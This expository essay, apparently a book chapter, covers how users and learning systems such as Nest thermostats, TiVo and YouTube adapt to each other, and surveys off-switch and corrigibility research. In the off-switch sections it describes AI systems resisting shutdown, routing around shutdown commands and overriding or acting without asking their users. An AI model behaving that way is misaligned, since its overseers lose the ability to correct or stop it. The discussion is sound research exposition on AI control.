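Taste in music or films may be easier to change than political opinion, because people have less at stake. In a 2013 study that Carroll and colleagues cite, Adomavicius and colleagues found that viewers who saw a recommender's predicted rating for a programme gave ratings closer to that prediction. But a rating given just after seeing a prediction is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste, which takes years to observe.

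Knight's 2026 paper, *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, presents a mathematical model which assumes that people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, up to a point, and then tire of it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, which summarises the model, he gives the example of hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America. A service that had tested it for a few weeks on fans of funk and disco would have seen low engagement and stopped recommending it. The prediction that they didn't like hip-hop would have been accurate, but they would never have had the chance to learn to like it.

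Knight separates two causes. A service may correctly model how familiarity works but judge its recommendations over too short a period to see a new taste develop. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality and fail to account for how its own recommendations affect it. In the second case, it plays a good song until people are sick of it, records the drop in engagement and never learns that a break from the song would have restored their enjoyment. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because they correctly describe listeners who keep getting the same recommendations.

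In the model, moderate errors make listeners better off in the long run because they expose people to unfamiliar styles and give them a break from their favourites. But too much randomness makes listeners worse off, because the service loses information about what they like.

In the gossip example, a long horizon gave the system an incentive to change the user. Knight's listeners have a different problem, because a short horizon keeps the system from helping them develop new tastes. A penalty for departing from initial preferences would protect the subscriber from gossip, but it would also give a music service another incentive to keep playing funk. The random baseline is less restrictive, since random recommendations would include some hip-hop.

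Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, notes that Knight tested the model with 1,000 simulated trials and no human participants. The benefit of errors depends on the assumed rise and fall of enjoyment, and we can't observe how tastes in the 1970s would have changed with a streaming service. A platform would have to run an experiment for years to observe a full cycle of taste, which Dolan considers generally impractical for technology companies. Records from before and after a service introduced highly targeted recommendations might show whether people began to tire of genres sooner.

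## How users and systems adapt to each other, and how both can end up worse off

A system can change what people do without changing what they like. People often work out, or guess, how a learning system will react to them, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she expects that playing it will bring ten more like it. She is a *strategic user*, someone who acts partly to influence what the system will infer and show later. The system then learns from her adjusted behaviour, and its next decisions give her reasons to adjust again.

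### A house with a price on complaints

The computer scientist Michael Mozer tried this on himself. He equipped his own home with sensors and a program that controlled the lighting and heating, and lived with it for several months. The project's slides, titled *adaptive house*, give the program two aims, to anticipate what the resident wanted and to save energy. It learned from his manual adjustments and from energy costs, and looked for the way of running the house that minimised:

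long-run average of (discomfort cost + energy cost)

To add the two costs together, Mozer had to put a price on discomfort. He charged the controller one cent for each *override*, which is when a user directly reverses a system's decision.

Suppose the lights in a room use 100 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an hour of light costs one cent. Dimming the lights to cut their power by 30 per cent saves 0.3 cents an hour. The controller gains by dimming if it predicts an override in fewer than three hours out of ten. Someone who got up to correct the lights every fifth hour would not do so often enough to stop the dimming.

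If the controller dimmed the lights and Mozer left them alone, it treated the new setting as acceptable and could try a dimmer one. This procedure finds the dimmest light that a person won't bother to correct, which may be much dimmer than they would choose.

Mozer also adapted to the program that controlled his heating, which had to predict when he would get home so that the house would be warm. He reported that he began keeping the hours it predicted, which would make its predictions more accurate without improving the program. Regular hours did him no obvious harm, but it was impossible to tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the program had adapted to him or he had adapted to it.

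Mozer knew how his house worked. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) report his conclusion that adaptive homes need to "educate" their occupants so that people can act sensibly when the system fails. The people Yang and Newman studied had received very little such education.

### The thermostat and the visiting daughter

In 2012 Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households that had bought a Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning. Participants in ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest built a heating and cooling schedule from the manual changes people made. It also switched to an energy-saving temperature if its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

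One owner was happy with his Nest thermostat in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest added the change to its schedule as if they would want it every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. The thermostat had recorded the change correctly but had no information about who it was for or how long she was staying. Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag such exceptions.

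Other owners changed their behaviour to get better results. One adjusted the temperature constantly in his first week because it was fun, and found that the schedule this produced was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, limiting himself to three changes a day. The new schedule may have been tidier, but the Nest was now learning only from the changes he allowed himself to make, not from every time he felt too hot or too cold. He later deleted some temporary changes that the thermostat had stored, and it stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

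Another man was working at home when the room kept getting hotter. The Nest hadn't detected him and had switched to its away setting, and the temperature had reached about 80°F. He turned the away feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been cooling an empty house all day. He regretted turning the feature off, but didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

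In a third household, the Nest kept switching to its away setting while people were home, so they pressed it to show they were there. Later it stopped switching when they went out. The owner suspected they had pressed it too often and taught it that somebody was always home. Months later he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. He needed to correct it less if his first theory was right, but if the second was right, his corrections had made no difference and he needed to move the thermostat.

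Yang and Newman call this process *co-adaptation*, in which people adjust to a system that is adjusting to them. They write that more than half of their participants thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough, though they list only nine who thought so and eight who thought the learning worked poorly. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular schedules or constant temperatures, so their past settings were a good guide to what they would want.

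The participants were mostly affluent and good with technology, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men. They were using the first version of the product. The study therefore can't show how common these problems are with learning thermostats in general. But if people who enjoyed tinkering with a thermostat couldn't work out what it was learning from them, less interested users probably wouldn't have done better.

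### Correcting a video recorder

TiVo, a digital video recorder, recorded the programmes its owners requested and others that it predicted they would like. These predictions could be wrong in many ways. In 2002, when TiVo had about 500,000 subscribers, the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed several who had tried to correct them. A forum post by vniow, *what to do when your tivo thinks youre a pregnant gay man*, reproduces the article.

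A straight film executive in Los Angeles found that his TiVo kept recording programmes with gay themes. He tried to correct it by recording war films and other "guy stuff", but he said he "overcompensated", and the TiVo began to record documentaries about Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann.

A lawyer in Philadelphia gave a thumbs-down to everything Korean after his TiVo recorded Korean news for no apparent reason. The next day it recorded the Chinese news. A system administrator went through the listings giving a thumbs-down to religious programmes, and then got films about murders. He didn't want the recorder "thinking I'm an ax murderer", so he rejected those too and added some cookery shows.

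The executive had pushed too hard, but the lawyer's problem was that his thumbs-down rejected one programme without showing what he disliked about it. It might have been the language, the country or the fact that it was news. A recommender has to generalise from each correction, and it can do so wrongly each time.

Some users managed to correct the suggestions they received. A television writer recorded bikini shows to get rid of unwanted suggestions and was satisfied with the result, although the recordings surprised his wife. A Netflix customer stopped the service from recommending films about gangster rappers by giving bad ratings to everything starring Ice Cube. A salon owner and his partner, whose TiVo had correctly inferred that they were gay, tried for fun to mislead it with very different programmes, but it kept recording gay shows.

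A humorous column in Time describes a longer struggle with a TiVo. The device suggested teenage comedies, so the columnist spent a Sunday giving a thumbs-up to hockey and to anything with "sex" in the title. It then scheduled recordings of documentaries about ants and termites. After several months, he says, it had learned what he liked, and he admits that he enjoyed one of the teenage comedies.

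Journalists chose these anecdotes because they were funny, so they don't show how often corrections failed. The owners were also guessing about cause and effect. The executive had no way to check whether his war films had caused TiVo to record the Nazi documentaries or whether it would have recorded them anyway.

### How exaggerated corrections can make things worse

A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows when overcompensating helps and when it backfires. Suppose a thermostat's estimate of the temperature someone wants is wrong by e degrees. She corrects it but exaggerates by a factor k, perhaps because it seemed to ignore her last correction. If the room is 2 degrees too warm and k is 0.5, she turns it down by 3 degrees. The thermostat changes its estimate by a fraction η of the correction, which is its learning rate. The next error is then:

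next error = e(1 − η(1 + k))

The table starts with a room that is 2 degrees too warm. Negative numbers mean that it is too cold.

| Learning rate η | Exaggeration k | First error | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | −5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

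If the system learns fast, a user who corrects it honestly is soon comfortable. If she exaggerates by 1.5, the room swings between too warm and too cold indefinitely, and if she exaggerates by 2, the swings grow. If the system learns slowly, exaggerating by 2 makes her comfortable sooner than honest corrections would. The error shrinks only if the exaggeration, k, is less than 2/η − 1, where η is the learning rate. This limit is 1.5 for the fast learner and 19 for the slow one. A user who doesn't know the learning rate can't tell whether exaggerating will help.

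The model also shows how two changes that each help alone can combine badly. Suppose η is 0.4 and the user doesn't exaggerate, so each correction removes 40 per cent of the error. If she starts exaggerating by 1.5, a single correction removes all of it. If the company instead notices that its thermostat learns slowly and raises η to 0.8, each correction removes 80 per cent. If both happen, the temperature swings for ever, and the user and the company can each blame the other's behaviour.

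A real person would probably notice the swings and correct more gently. The model also describes only one quantity, so it fits the film executive's story better than the lawyer's. TiVo could not have determined whether the lawyer objected to the language or to the news, whatever the value of k.

### When the user stops correcting

A user who finds that her corrections achieve little may give up instead of exaggerating them. In the table, a slow learner reduces an error of 2 degrees to 1.8 after an honest correction, and she might not feel the difference.

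A system that treats silence as satisfaction will then misjudge what users want. Suppose a woman likes her lights at 8 on a scale of 10 and complains only if they fall below 6. A controller that dims them until she complains will settle at 6. If she later decides that complaining is pointless and puts up with anything above 3, it will settle at 3. It now uses less energy and receives fewer overrides, so both costs in the measure Mozer used for his house have fallen, even though the woman is worse off.

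People often put up with settings they dislike. One participant in the Nest study found her old thermostat so confusing that, when the air conditioning made her cold in summer, she wore a sweatshirt indoors instead of changing the setting. Anyone judging by her adjustments alone would have thought she was comfortable.

*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes another woman, who had a manual thermostat. She came home and forgot to turn the heating up from 64°F to her usual 70°F, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. A learning thermostat could have inferred from those two days that the household preferred 64°F, when in fact she hadn't noticed the temperature and her husband was cold.

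The same researchers interviewed 15 people from nine of the original Nest households again, after they had owned the thermostat for 12 to 21 months. In the first months, many owners had adjusted it often and looked for ways to save energy. Later they used it less and settled into patterns in which they missed opportunities to save. A company that counted manual changes would have seen them fall and might have concluded that its schedules had improved.

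In some homes that conclusion may have been right, because a thermostat that has learned perfectly also needs no corrections, and wasted energy doesn't prove that anyone was uncomfortable. But you can't tell a satisfied household from a resigned one by the number of corrections, and a company that tries to minimise corrections has reason to count both as successes.

### How often people act strategically

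In a real service, users' behaviour and the system's recommendations influence each other, so it is hard to tell whether anyone is acting strategically. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided this problem by building a music player that chose songs at random, regardless of what listeners did. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

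The researchers varied only what they told participants. At the start, they told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They gave a third group no such information.

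People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as those who had heard that listening time mattered. People also behaved differently on almost every measure when they were promised recommendations.

The first result may have an innocent explanation, because telling people that an algorithm takes account of a button may sound like asking them to press it. Cen and colleagues reply that this can't explain why promising recommendations had an effect, since that promise didn't favour any particular button. Their reply is good but not conclusive. If people pressed the buttons to improve their recommendations, the information about likes should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't, but the researchers found no significant difference. They point out that people may bring habits from real services into the experiment, which would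 make the two groups more alike.

Pressing "like" more often is also a fairly harmless strategy, because it can give the system clearer information. Hiding a real preference is more damaging. Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a cat video she would enjoy but fears that watching it will fill her feed with cats. Suppose the video is worth 1 point to her. If she watches it, her next ten videos will be about cats and worth 0.3 points each. If she skips it, they will be more varied and worth 0.6 each. Watching gives her 1 + 3 = 4 points and skipping gives her 6, so she skips it, and the service records that she isn't interested in cats.

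How a user behaves depends partly on how she thinks the algorithm works. If she thinks it counts views, she might skip a video she would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. If she thinks it counts only likes, she might watch the video but not like it. Users with the same tastes can therefore leave different records. This makes it harder for a company to use old data to predict how people will respond to a new algorithm, because the data partly reflect how they adapted to the old one.

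In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported acting strategically on real services. Some ignored things they liked, browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The question gave examples, including pressing thumbs-up on Spotify just to get similar songs, which may have encouraged people to remember doing such things.

Cen and colleagues also describe a 2023 paper by Haupt and colleagues, which combines survey evidence with a mathematical model. In that model, strategic users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, and this affects minorities in particular. Someone who likes both chart hits and Portuguese fado, for example, might skip the hits because playing them would make her look like everybody else. She misses songs she enjoys, while most fans of chart hits can play what they like and still get suitable recommendations.

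*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, expects users to behave mostly non-strategically. Part of the disagreement is over what "strategic" means. The paper suggests that someone who plans ahead may still count as non-strategic if she treats the recommender's rules as fixed or believes that it is trying to serve her. By that definition, the woman who skips the cat video might not be strategic, but the company has the same problem whatever we call her. Cen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people adjust their behaviour when they have a reason to and know how, but we can't infer how much they do it at home from ten minutes with an unfamiliar music player.

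### When a system assumes that it is being taught

*Literal or Pedagogic Human* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who does whatever suits her, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that show the system what she wants. The paper shows that assuming users are pedagogic can be riskier than assuming they are literal, even when some of them are trying to teach the system.

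In their example, a robot watches someone walk to her destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't, both use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out treating the grass as equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees her use the pavement. It should now put the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three if it assumes she is literal, and at zero if it assumes she is teaching. As an invented example of why this matters, suppose the robot later gains 3 points for crossing the grass if that is allowed, loses 1 if it isn't, and gets nothing for using the pavement.

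| The person is | The robot assumes that she is | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.75 |

A robot that assumes the person is literal always crosses the grass, because even a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 points outweighs the risk of losing 1. A robot that assumes the person is a teacher crosses only if it saw her cross. This robot is always right with a real teacher, but it misses half of the opportunities with a literal person.

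Milli and Dragan prove that the pairs keep this order, apart from possible ties, in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. The proof has two steps. First, a robot that correctly assumes a person is literal makes the best possible use of her behaviour, so a robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching can't do better. Second, a person who teaches a robot that assumes she is literal does at least as well as one who doesn't teach it. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that she isn't.

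They checked this against data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, with each colour either safe or dangerous. Some participants only had to earn points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. A robot that assumed people were teaching it did badly with those who were only earning points, as the theory predicted. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with those who were trying to teach. Only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a literal person.

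A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring their goals. This is compatible with the encouraging result from Hong and colleagues, because a better model of people's choices lowered only the upper limit on the error.

The advice to assume literal behaviour doesn't hold for the thermostat user who exaggerates. With η = 0.8 and k = 2, she does worse by exaggerating than by correcting honestly, so the second step of the proof fails. A thermostat that assumed she was exaggerating, and divided her corrections by three, would remove 80 per cent of the error each time. If she was in fact being literal, it would still remove about 27 per cent. Here, assuming exaggeration is safer than taking her literally. The proof applies only to people whose attempts to teach the system help, or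 at least do no harm, and the film executive with the war films may not have been one of them.

### How far ahead a user has to look

The person and robot in Milli and Dragan's work share a goal, but a user and a feed that maximises engagement may not. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali asks what it takes for a user to steer such an algorithm. He models this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Each type of user moves first by deciding how often she will engage with each kind of content, and the algorithm responds with the recommendations that produce the most engagement. Many other models have the platform move first, but Shirali reverses the order because a modern service has enough data to learn what its users consistently do and adapt to it.

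One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate system 2 decides whether to start listening to what the service recommends. Her impulsive system 1 decides how long she goes on. Suppose the recommendations have these values:

| Recommendation | Value to her | Songs she plays if she starts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm music | 10 | 4 |
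| The singer | 9 | 8 |

If she accepts everything, the algorithm recommends the singer every time, because the singer gets twice as much listening. If she refuses, she gets nothing from that recommendation, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener she is and switches to calm music. Over T recommendations, refusing gives her 10(T − 1) points and accepting gives her 9T, so refusing is better only if T is more than 10.

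Shirali's own calculation makes future rewards count for less than immediate ones, but it produces the same threshold:

horizon needed = value of preferred content / (value of preferred content − value of tempting content)

He calls this horizon the burden of alignment. She would need to look 2.5 recommendations ahead if the singer were worth 6 points to her, and 100 ahead if the singer were worth 9.9. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting content every time. In the example, she loses a point on each recommendation, and the algorithm has in effect trained her, although she moved first.

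The burden also depends on what other listeners want. The calculation applies when too few of them want calm music to change the algorithm's default recommendations. If enough of them want it, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start and she has nothing to refuse.

A button can shorten the horizon. Suppose she can click to show that she isn't interested, which takes effort worth 0.5 points. The algorithm can learn from the click what kind of listener she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. She can accept the singer slightly less than half the time, which is worth about 4.5 points, or 4 after subtracting the effort of clicking. Her total is then 4 + 10(T − 1), which exceeds 9T once T is more than 6, so the horizon falls from 10 recommendations to 6. She benefits because she can show her tastes without giving up as much music. The effort itself doesn't help her,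 and if clicking took only 0.1 points of effort, the horizon would fall to 5.6.

But even when the algorithm has identified her perfectly from the click, it still recommends whatever gets the most listening, whether or not that serves her interests. If she went on accepting the singer more than half the time, the singer would average more than four songs per recommendation and still beat calm music. The button works only because she is also willing to turn the singer down.

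The same conflict can arise with a chatbot that charges for each call, if an engineer wants a quick answer but the company earns more from a long conversation. The engineer has to give up something now to get a more useful chatbot later.

Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each option and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Real users know less than this, so his horizons probably understate the difficulty. The Nest owner first blamed his own button-pressing and, months later, the thermostat's position. He didn't know which of his actions the thermostat was learning from, so he could not have calculated how long it would take for a correction to be worth the effort.

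## Overrides and user controls

An override is both a command and evidence about what the user wants. Someone who turns a learning thermostat up to 75°F one evening wants a warmer room now, but the thermostat can also use the change to predict what she will want on other evenings. It should nearly always obey her at once. How much it should learn from the change depends on why she made it, which the dial doesn't record.

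### A command for now and evidence for later

A learning thermostat can fail to obey a command, or obey it and learn the wrong thing from it. One owner in the study by Yang and Newman called the Nest "arrogant" because it did not keep to the temperature set for the evening. In the home with the visiting daughter, the thermostat obeyed the command but wrongly treated it as evidence of a lasting change. An ordinary programmable thermostat makes neither mistake, but it never learns, so someone whose taste has changed must turn the dial every evening or rewrite the schedule.

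One solution is to obey every time but learn slowly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the user now wants warmer evenings for good. If she does, she turns the heating up on 90 per cent of evenings. If she doesn't, she still turns it up on 20 per cent of them, perhaps because she has a cold. Treating the evenings as independent gives:

| Evenings in a row with the same override | Chance that her preference has changed |
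|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 91% |

If a user turns up the heat on three evenings, a thermostat that then changed its schedule would usually be right, and her overrides would have kept her warm on all three. But the overrides would look the same if she only wanted more heat while her daughter was visiting for two weeks.

Even a perfectly sensible override can leave its purpose unclear. Suppose someone turns off the heating at bedtime, either to save money or because she likes a cool bedroom. Turning it off is her only good option for saving money, but opening a window would cool the room equally well. A system that initially considered the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that she is saving money at two in three. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that what a system can learn is limited in this way whenever every action that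 suits the person's real goal would also suit another goal.

Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which the system learns from ordinary behaviour by default and the user marks only the inputs it should not learn from. The father could have turned the temperature down and marked the change as temporary. This requires less effort than a special training period or regular schedule reviews, which Yang and Newman doubt anyone would put up with for a thermostat.

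A flag would be easy to build but harder to use well. People don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional. It may be easier to tell afterwards, but Yang and Newman say it is unclear when or how a system should ask. They proposed the idea without testing it. A flag also can't show what the system should do instead, such as prepare for the daughter's next visit. If the system treats every unflagged change as normal, forgetting to flag an exception has the same effect as endorsing it.

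Some people already improvise ways to keep some behaviour out of what a system learns from. Some listeners, for instance, browse in private mode. One Nest owner programmed his schedule by hand because he thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low, and he didn't want the thermostat to learn from them. If the thermostat had let people flag changes to ignore, his family might have flagged different ones than he would have.

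### The off-switch game

A thermostat can't stop its owner from turning the dial, but a more capable system might be able to prevent people from switching it off, and a fixed goal may give it a reason to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which might resist being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that is trying to serve a person should leave its off switch enabled. The robot moves first. It can take a possible action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

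Suppose the action is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, the averages are:

acting at once = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

waiting for a perfect judge = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

waiting for a judge who errs = 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 2 − 0.4 × ε × 2 = 1.2 − 2ε

The robot should therefore wait as long as ε is below 0.4. As it becomes more confident that the action is good, it has less to gain from waiting:

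| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5% of the time |

With equal gains and losses, the robot should wait if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who judges the robot's action perfectly is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad for her. The result depends on her decision giving the robot information about the action's value. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would be equally likely whether the action was good or bad, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting for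 one.

A robot that is certain of what a person wants will defer to that person only if they never make mistakes. Not deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For adults, they use a choice model much like the video service's, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

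Responding to these results by making a robot doubt itself more than it should can make it less useful. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of being good and the person errs 20 per cent of the time, acting is worth 1.6 and waiting for her decision is worth only 1.4, but a robot with too much doubt would wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

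The game also assumes that asking does not inconvenience the person. If an interruption takes 1 point from her payoff, the robot with 60 per cent confidence should act without asking, even if she is a perfect judge, because waiting is now worth only 0.2. An assistant that asks about everything would be safe in the original game, but people in an office would find it unbearable. The game gives the robot no other way to learn about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had one, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

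### Obedience when the system has the wrong model

Some of the orders a person gives a robot over time will be mistakes. If someone has set her heating to 68°F every evening for a month and then enters 86°F, she has probably swapped the digits. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot can do better than one that follows every order. The robot has to infer the person's preferences from all their orders and choose the action that is best on average given what it has learned, and it gains from this only if it sometimes disobeys.

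The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what she might want. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models that left out features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, but still did better than robots that simply followed orders. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore err on the side of including extra features.

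Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period, in which the robot obeys a fixed number of orders and checks whether its model can explain them. Suppose a thermostat's model includes only warmth and cost, and the user picks a colder, more expensive setting because it is quieter. No weighting of warmth and cost can explain this choice. If the robot meets many such orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders helped robots with incomplete models and did not make the others perform worse.

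The evening owner's complaint shows why this is hard to apply in a home. A thermostat that overrides a setting of 86°F as a slip may also override 75°F when its owner means it. If it asked her whether she meant 86°F and obeyed her answer, it could catch slips without overriding settings she wants.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result fails when people most need the switch. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. Carey imagines a system that is properly uncertain which of two preferences a person has, but may contain a programming error that flips a sign.

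| | If she has preference A | If she has preference B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty system | 2 | 54 |
| True value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty system is uncertain about her preference but believes that the risky action is better in either case, so nothing she tells it will change its choice. If the two preferences are equally likely and 10 per cent of systems have the error, 5 per cent of cases end in a loss of 50. That lowers the average by 2.5 points, which is more than she can gain in the remaining cases. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the system decides whether to comply.

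Hard-coding the system to shut down on command does help. The user can order the safe action, then shut the system down if it does something else. A working system earns 1 point and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But in another version of the example, the faulty system can take a route on which the shutdown command doesn't work, and it does. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down makes working systems shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned removes the problem only if avoiding the command reduces its reward. If avoiding the command increases its reward even slightly, the system will avoid it.

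Carey's objection would hold even with less extreme numbers. A system defers because it assigns some probability to the person knowing better, so an error that reduces that probability to zero also removes its reason to defer. The trial period has a similar weakness. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It observes a person repeatedly choosing the good action, counts every prediction as correct, and then continues performing the bad action forever.

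Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can check thoroughly, and which works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. For an ordinary thermostat, a switch that cuts the power is enough, because it works without the learning system having to interpret a command.

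### When the system knows things the user doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a well-designed assistant may do best by not asking.

In the main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code to delete the files, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

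| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, and the user answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

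Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her limited messages can also make it ask less.

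The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows. If the assistant in the first example could report which code it had, it could always ask, and she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Designers should therefore make sure that a request for permission includes the facts the user needs to judge it. More requests without those facts may not make her any safer.

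Garber and colleagues assume that the assistant shares the user's goals and has calculated the payoffs correctly, so its unrequested actions help her on average. If its model contained an error like the one Carey describes, she would have no chance to stop those actions. A company that can't rule out such errors may reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep the user in charge.

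### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

A feed gives its users buttons for rejecting recommendations, but the company that runs it decides what each button does. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested four of these buttons on YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the study had 22,722 volunteers and analysed almost 568 million videos.

In the study described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike". In the control group, it sent nothing. The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected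 one. Research assistants rated about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla used these ratings to train a model that estimated the similarity of the rest.

The table compares each group with the control group. It also includes Mozilla's suggestion about how users might understand each button.

| Signal sent to YouTube | How a user might understand it | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | An instruction | 43% |
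| Remove from watch history | An instruction | 29% |
| Dislike | A preference | 12% |
| Not interested | A preference | 11% |

The signals that sound like commands worked better than those that sound like evidence, though the wording may not be the reason, since Mozilla doesn't know how YouTube processes them. In the control group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the rejected channel. "Don't recommend channel", the clearest command, reduced this to about 0.1 per cent, when most people would expect zero. Some users who still saw the channel may have gone back to it themselves, though Mozilla thinks it unlikely that this explains every case.

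The problem may feel smaller to a user than the percentages make it look, because Mozilla's model estimated that only 2.3 per cent of pairs in the control group were bad. If the button for blocking a channel prevented 43 per cent of those, bad recommendations would fall from 23 per thousand to about 13. The percentages in the table come from pairs that Mozilla picked for checking, so they may not apply exactly to all recommendations.

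Mozilla didn't ask people about each new video, so it also had to define a bad recommendation by its similarity to a video the person had rejected. Someone who rejects one clip from a horror film may still want others, and YouTube would then be right to keep recommending them. Other volunteers clearly got what they had tried to avoid. One removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and three months later was still getting medical horror stories with almost identical titles.

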